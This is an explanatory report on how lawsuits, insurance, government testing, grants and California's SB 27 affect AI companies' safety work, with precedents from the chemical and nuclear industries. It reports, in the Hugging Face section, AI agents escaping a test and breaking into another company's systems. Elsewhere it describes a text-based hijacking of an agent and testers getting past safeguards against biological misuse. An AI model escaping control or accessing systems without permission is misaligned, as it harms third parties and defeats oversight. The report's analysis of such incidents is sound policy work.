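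Publicity can also lead to safety work without a chatbot lawsuit. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed that rule and, about two weeks later, said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide or romance with teenagers. The comparison is imperfect because Meta was already facing many lawsuits over social media, but it suggests that OpenAI and Character would have done some of this work even if no bereaved parent had sued.

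The effects of lawsuits and publicity are also hard to separate because lawsuits create publicity. Most people learned about the two boys' deaths because their parents sued, and both families' testimony helped put chatbots on the Senate's agenda. The lawsuits may therefore have caused more safety work than the threat of damages alone would have.

The causal link is much clearer when a settlement itself requires the change. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to end a trial over teenage social media addiction and settle claims by nearly every state. Meta might have introduced some of those measures anyway, but it can no longer quietly drop them. The settlement doesn't bind Meta's competitors, and Fortune reports that Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures. OpenAI has also asked for policies that apply to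 the whole industry.

Most of this safety work concerns frequent harms to customers, the kind that Tsoy's model covers. Some of the states want to go much further and have asked for restrictions on developing self-improving AI unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the AI is aligned with human values. A court that agreed would be using a consumer protection law to control one of the largest risks in AI, which judges may hesitate to do.

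### The Hugging Face lawsuits

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company whose model wrote a computer worm during a test, escaped and damaged millions of machines. They thought the company could be liable for careless development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did something similar on a smaller scale when they escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

Duball's report on the September accord mentions a class action over the break-in, but other outlets describe a suit by a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, that doesn't ask for damages. Lotz (2026) reported the suit on 29 September in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and wants a court to forbid it from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, including through its agents.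 OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The group also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create strict liability, so someone suing for negligence would still have to show that the company was careless.

A bigger difficulty for the group is that it wasn't the victim. To sue under the state's unfair competition law, it has to show that it was injured itself. It cites dozens of hours that its staff diverted from other projects to brief people about the break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The group's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing, which he attributed to "structural reasons". A platform for AI developers may not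 want to sue one of the largest developers. Shavell described this problem, in which a company causes harm but the victim may never sue.

California can sue even when it is not the victim. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state alleges that OpenAI tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer faces (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

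The state wants a court order, the return of OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 in fines if each of 80 incidents were one violation, but $2.5 billion if it had misled a million Californians and each person counted separately.

OpenAI's main response to the break-in was to slow its training and expand its monitoring in August. Neither suit can have directly caused this, because both came later. The expectation of lawsuits may have contributed, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI that month, but OpenAI also had to reassure its customers and follow its own safety framework.

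The lawsuits could make companies less open about their failures. Much of the nonprofit's complaint draws on OpenAI's technical report on the break-in and METR's independent report, both released on 26 August. A company that sees its own report quoted against it may write a vaguer one next time. OpenAI may already have become more guarded. According to California, the company answered a subpoena in September mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

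### How a promise becomes the standard of care

Lawsuits can also give voluntary commitments some of the force of law, since courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety customs as evidence of negligence. Suppose that by 2028 all six companies that signed the September 2026 accord have independent auditors. A seventh developer, which never signed, has none, and its model causes an accident that an auditor would probably have prevented. The victims' lawyers could call an expert to testify that auditing had become normal in the industry.

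Signing a commitment to hire auditors would be weaker evidence of an industry custom than hiring them. If the six companies had signed but never hired auditors, the seventh could argue that auditing was only an aspiration. It could also argue that auditing made sense only for much larger companies.

This process mostly affects companies that do less than the rest of the industry. It gives the most careful company little reason to do more, since nobody will call it negligent for stopping at what everyone else does. Companies may even collectively avoid an expensive precaution if they realise that juries will expect it of them once they adopt it.

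Courts can demand more than industry custom, though. In 1932, an American appeals court heard a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Their crews had missed the weather forecast because they had no working radios. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because radios were cheap and useful, and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A victim of an AI accident could make the same argument about a precaution that only one developer takes, citing that developer as proof that the precaution is practical.

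A company can also be sued for breaking its own promise. If it tells customers that it tests every model for 30 days but stops after 10, a state can accuse it of deception even if the promise itself carries no legal penalty. California has made this kind of claim against OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about its testing. Like SB 53's fines, such claims make companies more likely to keep precise promises but less likely to make them.

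### What Anthropic told investors

AI companies know that they could face large claims. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned public share sale. In it, the company warns investors that a severe AI incident could expose it to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also warns that the damage might be too large or too unfamiliar for insurers to cover, even collectively.

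In *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) lists other legal risks from the prospectus, including a Federal Trade Commission demand for information, unlimited promises to cover other parties' losses, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover.

The prospectus is weak evidence that liability leads to more safety work. A company selling shares lists every serious risk it can think of, because investors can sue if it leaves one out. Anthropic also warns investors that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, so the prospectus includes reasons both for and against more testing. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

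The warning about insurance is more informative. Companies normally insure against losses too large to bear, and an insurer with money at stake might make them more careful. If insurers can't cover an AI catastrophe, insurance won't make AI companies more careful about causing one unless someone creates an insurer that can cover it.

### The case for compulsory catastrophe insurance

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that governments should require a few major AI developers to insure themselves against catastrophes. In the trillion-dollar example, suppose the company had to buy cover for the $800 billion it couldn't pay. A fair premium would be $2.4 billion without the precaution and $1.6 billion with it. The precaution would save the company $800 million in premiums, on top of the $200 million it would already save in expected damages. Unlike Weil's punitive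 damages, the premium would affect the company's decision even if there had never been a near miss.

Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to prevent this by charging riskier customers more, making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those that don't take certain precautions. They can also fund safety research. Insurance leads to more safety only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

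Trout thinks insurers are most likely to bring about more safety work on catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers. Customers already punish companies for everyday product faults, so insurers have less to add there. With catastrophes, the company can't pay for all the harm, its rivals are pushing it to hurry, and its founders may be too optimistic about their own work. An insurer has a strong reason to correct that optimism because it would pay for the founders' mistakes.

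Trout wants the insurance requirement to cover only catastrophic risks and to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. A single insurer wouldn't have to lower its standards to keep customers from going to a competitor. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would then be insuring itself.

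A mutual could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. In the earlier spillover example, a safety method cost $10 million but was worth only $4 million to each of five developers. A mutual that covered all five would save $20 million, so it could pay for the method and share it.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if AI companies have to buy insurance. However, the company did not fund the research, and a single mutual owned by the developers might leave little business for an outside insurer. The conflict of interest is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't justify dismissing it.

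### Nuclear insurance

Nuclear power is the closest precedent, and Trout wrote an earlier paper on its lessons for AI. Since 1957, American law has required operators of nuclear power plants to carry liability insurance. Each site now has about $500 million of cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion. The operators also own a mutual that insures their plants against damage and bases its premiums partly on each plant's results in the industry's own safety reviews.

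This system shows that insurers can cover a new technology before it has had many accidents. It also gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety, because all of them pay if one has a disaster. A similar rule would make it harder for AI developers to ignore a careless rival.

But it is difficult to tell how much safer insurance has made nuclear plants, because government inspectors have been checking the same plants throughout and can shut them down. Congress has also shielded the industry from claims above the $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, so American nuclear operators would be judgment-proof for most of a disaster that size.

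An AI mutual would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. If the mutual could raise only $50 billion, the company in the example would have $250 billion at stake instead of $200 billion. The precaution would then be worth $250 million to the company, still only half its $500 million cost.

### Cyber insurance

By contrast, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that experience with cybersecurity insurance should make people doubt that lawsuits and insurers will make AI safe. Companies have bought insurance against hacking for more than two decades, but insurers have done much less to improve security than their supporters hoped.

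One reason is that insurers find it hard to learn which precautions work. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers often take charge after a company is hacked. To keep the findings out of court, they may tell investigators not to write a full report or not to share it with the insurer. The fear of liability can therefore keep insurers from getting the information they need to reduce the risk. AI is changing even faster than hacking did, so past accidents may be a poor guide to future ones.

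Insurers can also protect themselves by covering less. After a cyberattack attributed to Russia spread around the world in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Merck won in court. Lloyd's of London then told its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. This protected the insurers but did not help their customers prevent such attacks.

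Insurance does sometimes lead to more safety work. When ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many insurers began to insist that customers use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, although frightened companies might have adopted the measure anyway. Insurers also acted only after a wave of costly claims, and waiting for similar evidence about AI could mean waiting for a catastrophe.

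Trout's proposal avoids some of these problems. Cyber insurers compete for thousands of customers and often rely on questionnaires, whereas a single insurer with five or six customers could station engineers at each company. If a government made insurance compulsory, it could also require developers to share their incident reports with the insurer and forbid the insurer to exclude the worst cases from coverage.

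However, the developers that the mutual was supposed to restrain would still own it, and they might all prefer lower premiums and looser rules. Its inspectors would also see trade secrets that each developer wants to keep from the others. And because the law would forbid companies to operate without insurance, refusing to cover a company would be like refusing it a licence. A government that gave an insurer that much power would need to understand AI safety well enough to supervise the insurer.

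## What happens when government does, funds or fixes the amount of safety work?

Government testers have found flaws in AI products that the developers then fixed. This is some of the clearest evidence that a public measure has added to companies' safety work. Governments also pay for safety research, but the sums are tiny compared with the companies' research budgets. No government has yet set the amount of safety work a frontier developer must do, though a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would let the state do so.

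### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, tests leading models before their release and works with companies to make the models safer. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to the top models. Its tests cover hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

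The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with much less money. Congress set aside $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, while Britain gave its testers an initial £100 million in 2023.

In 2025, the American testers examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for a customer. They found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker could combine these with a trick that hijacks an agent through the text it reads, and so take over the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

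British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to changes. Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a way round them that worked for many kinds of request.

Cause and effect are unusually easy to connect in these cases, because testers reported a particular flaw and the company fixed it. By contrast, nobody can point to a test that a company ran because of SB 53. But the accounts of these fixes come mostly from the companies, which have little reason to publicise the reports they ignored. OpenAI might also have found the flaws itself a month later, in which case the government only made the fix happen sooner.

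The British testers have seen safeguards improve. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later. Testers still got through the safeguards of every system they tried. Government testing may explain part of the improvement, but the companies were also working on the problem themselves.

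Neither institute can order a company to fix a flaw or delay a release. If the developer in the running example let government testers in for the last week before launch and they found a serious problem on Sunday, it could still release on Monday. The developer might also cut its own testing because officials were doing some of it. The government would then be paying for work the company used to fund, and the total amount of testing might not change.

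Officials are most likely to contribute when they know something a company doesn't, such as secret information about weapons, or when no company would pay for the research. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute published a study of whether developers could make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The method worked and removed little else of value, but further training might undo it. Any developer can use that result, and this spillover discourages a single company from paying for such work but doesn't discourage a government institute.

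### Grants for safety research

The British institute also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which pays for work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The programme began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Grants go up to about £1 million each.

The Alignment Project's total of about $36 million is a lot of money for a university department but very little for an AI company. California's new bill counts a developer as "very large" only if it spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development, so the whole project amounts to less than 4% of one year's research spending at even the smallest company the bill would cover.

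Some of the £27 million came from companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, roughly what it earned every two and a half hours in the second quarter of 2026. Public money may have attracted this contribution, but OpenAI had already announced a $10 million grant programme for outside safety researchers in 2023. If it would otherwise have spent the £5.6 million on more of those grants, the Alignment Project changed who chose the projects but didn't increase total funding for safety research.

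### Does public money replace private money?

A grant can replace private spending in two ways. Most simply, a company can accept money for safety work it had already planned. Less obviously, in Tsoy's model, a subsidy to the firms using an AI system can lead the system's provider to do less safety work.

The other way is through hiring. Few people have the skills to test frontier models. If the British institute hires ten of them from OpenAI, the country does no more safety work than before unless OpenAI replaces them with people who would not otherwise have worked on safety. The move may still be worthwhile, since at the institute they can publish what they find and test every company's models.

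Public funding can also lead companies to spend more on safety. If a government pays to develop a good testing method, companies can test more cheaply, and a doctoral student on a public grant may later join a company's safety team.

Economists have measured which effect is bigger for research in general. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) studied 26 industries in 26 developed countries and, separately, a large group of French companies. Governments often fund industries that are already growing, so simply comparing public and private spending would mislead. To avoid this problem, the researchers used defence budgets. When a country's defence research budget rises, for example after a terrorist attack, aerospace companies get much of the extra money because they always do, whatever their commercial prospects. The researchers used this pattern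 to predict each industry's public funding, then looked at how much of their own money its companies went on to spend on research.

One study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%. At that rate, in an industry where the government spends $1 billion and companies spend $4 billion, an extra $100 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $200 million to $240 million.

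Safety grants will probably not have the same effect. A defence ministry usually wants to buy what its research produces, so a company that adds its own money may win a valuable contract. Most safety research has no such buyer. The percentages also make little sense when the public share is very small. Adding 10% to the Alignment Project would cost £2.7 million, which is very unlikely to raise the industry's own safety spending by 5%.

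A bigger problem is that the study counted private research of every kind. If a government paid an AI company to study how models reason, the company might spend more of its own money on making them reason better. An economist would record that extra spending as a success for public funding, but it could increase the risk. Governments can reduce that danger by giving grants to universities and nonprofits, or by paying for work with little commercial use.

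### Tax relief

A government could instead give companies a tax credit for safety research. American companies can already claim one for research in general, but it applies equally to capability and safety research. A credit for safety research alone would make it cheaper relative to other uses of a company's engineers.

There is good evidence that tax relief can increase research. In 2008, Britain extended its generous research tax relief for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger companies. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared companies just below the new size limit with those just above it. The companies that qualified did more research and obtained more patents, and the effect lasted up to seven years. But smaller firms are often short of money for research, whereas the companies training frontier models have raised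 many billions of dollars. Time and computing power probably limit their safety work more than cash does.

The design of the credit affects how much extra research the government gets for its money. Suppose a company spends $500 million a year on safety research, and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $550 million. If the credit covers all of the company's safety research spending, the government gives up $110 million in tax to get $50 million of extra research. If it covers only spending above the previous year's level, the same $50 million costs the government $10 million, though the company gets a smaller total reward and a reason not to raise its spending too quickly. A loss-making company such as OpenAI gains nothing immediately from either version unless the government pays the credit in cash.

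### California's SB 27

Becker's bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would control how the largest developers use their computers. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion, including staff pay, on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 calculations. Becker expects it to cover the five fastest-moving labs, Focal News reports in *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

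| Date | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Limit the share of computing that a company can use for frontier AI research and development, and make it wait before using a new model for that research |
| July 2027 | Let the state's Office of Emergency Services set a minimum amount of computing for safety, or slow AI progress in other ways |
| 1 October 2028 | Require independent checks of the companies' monthly reports on how they use their computing |

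Nobody can yet say whether SB 27 would change much, because its most important numbers are missing. The bill leaves blank the percentage for the research cap and the length of the waiting period, and it would let the state set the safety minimum. The fine for each violation and each day is the greater of $1 million or a share of worldwide revenue, but that share is also blank.

Only the minimum directly requires more safety work. A cap on capability research frees computing that the company can use for anything else, including serving customers, which brings in money. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an imaginary company that cuts capability research from 66% of its computing to 20%. The share it uses to serve customers rises from about 20% to 51%, taking up roughly two-thirds of the freed computing. The cap could still make the company safer by giving its safety researchers more time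 before the next model.

A minimum also changes what a company does only if it is higher than what the company already does. If California required 5% of research compute to go to safety, Anthropic, which reported 6% for one week in July, would not have to change anything, while a developer at 1% would have to do five times as much. To set the right level, the state would need to know roughly what each company does now, so the monthly reports may need to come first. The Office of Emergency Services would review the limits every quarter, which would make a bad number easier to correct than in an ordinary law.

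A percentage has one advantage over the fixed amount OpenAI once promised, because it grows with the company. But this also weakens the cap, since a developer allowed to use up to 20% of its computing for research can double its research by doubling its computing. Mowshowitz reports that one OpenAI employee has mixed feelings about the bill, partly because of its fractional caps. Mowshowitz himself endorses the bill, although he would have considered it too risky a year ago.

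Becker and his allies argue that companies won't do this work without a law. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said that companies are "not willing to risk falling behind" (White 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A minimum would bind all five leading labs at once.

### How a company could fake it

The cheapest way to meet a minimum is to relabel existing work as safety work. The company described earlier, which could report a safety share of either 4% or 14%, would meet a 10% minimum just by reporting 14%. It could also rename projects that have little to do with safety. For example, a team that trains a model to make fewer coding mistakes might become the "reliability and safety" team.

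Companies have relabelled other spending as research when governments rewarded research. China used to give a lower tax rate to companies whose research spending passed a set share of their sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that many companies reported spending just enough to qualify, while their reported administrative costs fell suspiciously at the same point. They estimated that about 24% of the reported research spending was relabelled. The policy still produced real research, which suggests that relabelling would weaken a required minimum of safety work rather than defeat it.

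A company could also meet its minimum with safety work that is genuine but of little value. If it is short in the last week of the month, it can run the same automated test a thousand more times. A rule based on computing pushes companies towards the safety work that uses the most chips, even if they would learn more from reading transcripts.

SB 27's definitions also give companies other ways around its rules. Lifland and colleagues point out that the cap and the waiting period don't apply to models trained with less than 10^25 calculations. Because training methods keep improving, a new model below that threshold may be better at AI research than the older, larger models that companies would be allowed to use. A developer could also let a start-up do research with its models and then benefit from the results. Each company can choose how to measure its computing, so one with several types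 of chip could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.

Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors and strongly support it, which makes their long list of its weaknesses more credible. They want it to pass because they think it might, "quite optimistically", provide a year to do more safety research and negotiate a longer slowdown.

### Checking how the chips were used

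Dean and Larsen's proposal of November 2026 describes how an outsider could catch much of this. Every company would keep a database of all its computing. For each research job, it would record who ran the job, on which chips and when, the code and data used, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. The company would convert computing on different chips into a common unit and use both AI and human judgment to separate capability research from everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would then verify them.

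The links between jobs matter most for catching relabelled work. Suppose a company lists a project as safety research, but the project produces a million examples of good computer code, and the company uses them a week later to train its next model. The project's name and description might look convincing, but an auditor who followed the data into the training run would see that the project was at least partly capability research.

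Dean and Larsen consider misclassifying capability research and hiding research on computers left out of the company's database to be among the most worrying forms of cheating. They suggest that companies first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, where the state could already punish false ones. Later, the disclosures could go in financial reports, where the penalties for misleading investors are heavier. A chief executive who had to vouch for the figures would also have a reason to check them internally.

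Even with thorough auditing, the expected error of about 6% could hide a company's failure to meet a 5% minimum. To make a minimum enforceable, a legislature therefore has to set it high or have the safety projects checked directly, instead of working out their total from everything else.

SB 27 postpones most of this problem. For its first 18 months, no independent party would have to verify the monthly reports, and the state could not audit them. The evaluators that AB 1 would place inside companies might do some of this checking.

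### Who gives up the computing?

A company that has to use more chips for safety can take them from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two options. The model covers one lab during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do a programmer's job and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The lab uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and its total computing doubles every six months.

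Two kinds of danger build up over the period. One accumulates every month that a dangerous model exists, and the other comes with each increase in capability, however quickly or slowly it happens. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both from then on. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the chance of a catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Suppose the lab raises safety's share of its computing from 5% to 15%. If the extra 10 percentage points come from the computing that serves customers, their share falls from 45% to 35%. Gan values customers' services by the square root of the computing behind them, so customers lose about 12% of the value for 18 months, but the next models still arrive on time.

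If the computing comes out of capability research, that research's share falls from 50% to 40%. In Gan's baseline, research speed also depends on the square root of computing, so research runs at about 89% of its normal speed and the period lasts a little over five weeks longer. Customers keep their 45% but wait longer for the best models. Safety researchers have more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but each dangerous model is also around for longer.

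Which option is better for customers depends largely on what happens to the capability researchers' chips at the end of the period, when the lab no longer needs them for research. If customers can have all of them, customers' share of computing rises from 45% to 95%. A five-week delay then deprives customers of a lot of computing, so it is better to take the computing for safety work from them during the takeoff. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, customers' share stays at 45%, a delay hurts them much less, and some of the computing should come from capability research. Gan puts the dividing line at a final customer share of 63.5%.

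The main results are for safety work that customers pay for. More of this work is done early, when it protects against more of the danger to come. Gan allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the extra safety work reduces it to 51%, and if the chance is 25%, the work reduces it to 14%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the chance by less than one further percentage point in either case.

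### What the result depends on

The 75% and the 25% are assumptions, as in Gan's model of three racing labs. The calibration comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which published Lifland and colleagues' analysis of SB 27 on its blog. The model therefore isn't independent support for that group's view of the danger.

The size of the reduction depends mostly on how well safety research works. By the formula above, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, requires cutting H roughly in half. Nobody knows whether tripling the computing used for safety would do that. If it cut H by only a quarter, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 65%, or from 25% to 19%. If the company met its target by relabelling other work as safety work, the chance might not fall at all.

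Whether the computing for safety work should come from capability research or from customer services depends on different assumptions. Capability research becomes the better source if cutting it causes little delay, if safety knowledge grows mainly with time instead of computing, or if each further cut to services hurts customers more than the last. The same is true if society is willing to give up more. If it would accept customers losing 34.5% of the value of their services instead of 11.5%, some of the computing should come from capability research regardless of what happens to the chips afterwards.

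The baseline's answer also depends on the 50% research share. Gan finds that if capability research takes more than 64% of a lab's computing, taking chips from research is the cheaper way to supply safety work, even when customers could use every chip taken. In one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the baseline's answer would be wrong for that lab, and SB 27's cap on research would be closer to the right approach than a safety minimum that the lab met by serving its customers less.

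Gan's analysis also gives the lab no active competitors. It represents the risk of being overtaken as a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. With real rivals, a lab that had to supply the computing power itself would probably protect its research and make customers wait, unless it was more worried about losing them.

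## What happened in older industries?

Voluntary safety promises have worked in some older industries and failed in others. Carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their new cars sold in the United States, and they did. American nuclear plants became safer after their owners began to inspect one another. Chemical companies that promised to cut pollution seem to have done worse than similar companies that made no promise. Success may have depended on whether outsiders could measure the outcome, whether rivals could see a breach, and whether companies faced a penalty for breaking the promise.

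### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between companies. In 1989, the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to join.

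Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but didn't specify the results companies had to achieve. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the industry association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

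This made free riding easy. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A company that does nothing therefore benefits from the better reputation that other members build.

King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. They studied 3,606 plants over ten years and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry. If the expected figure falls from 100 units to 80 in a year while a plant's emissions fall from 130 to 120, the plant has cut its pollution but dropped further behind its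 industry.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, but that calculation depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither method gave any sign that membership helped.

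Over the same ten years, the industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members. The industry total alone therefore doesn't show that Responsible Care worked. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by turning the attention of campaigners and officials to companies outside it. A comparison of members with non-members would miss that effect, and would also miss the effect of fear of new laws if it made every company clean up.

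### Fewer accidents, more pollution

Members of Responsible Care may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't show. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs it less because it has to do some of the work anyway. That pressure has no direct effect on Dow's plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana still pollute more when their owners join, membership is more likely to be the cause.

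Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no clear difference on average and an increase of 7% to 9% in only some calculations. But none of this work suggests that members cut pollution more on average.

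The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But after adjusting for the kind of company that joined, they estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 members' plants, a reduction of 69%.

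That estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than economists usually accept, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant even at that level. Matching members' plants with similar-looking plants outside the programme gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large.

If both results are right, companies kept the part of the promise that saved them money. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and that managers can prevent many accidents just by being more attentive. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals, so a company gained little by releasing less of them.

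### Did auditors help?

From 2005, the association required every member to get independent certification. This is probably the closest precedent for the auditors in the September 2026 accord, and it is discouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a 2014 draft covering 1,460 plants, found no significant effect on accidents.

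Neither result proves that certification was useless, because serious accidents are so rare that researchers could easily miss a modest improvement. But the certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the right management system, and a company can have an excellent system for managing pollution and still pollute heavily. The accord's auditors could run into the same problem.

### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

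In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect themselves. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, however well the others were run.

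The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling drew on Rees's work in 2011, when it considered whether oil companies should copy INPO. INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and another three or four preparing and writing up their findings. INPO had a budget of $99 million, almost $1 million per reactor, so it could match the industry's salaries and hire people who understood the plants as well as the staff did.

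The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave each plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a plant that got a 5 had to shut down. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Plants with good grades also paid lower insurance premiums.

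Embarrassment alone didn't always get plants to improve. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, arranged more inspections and met the owner's managers, but remained dissatisfied. In 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticized the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox, contrasting INPO with Responsible Care, cite Rees's description of the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

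American nuclear plants became safer. By 2011, they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the Deepwater Horizon commission reports that collective radiation accident rates were a sixth of their level in the 1980s. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined, which left no non-members for comparison, and the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The evidence for INPO's effect comes mainly from detailed accounts of how it changed particular plants, such as Peach Bottom.

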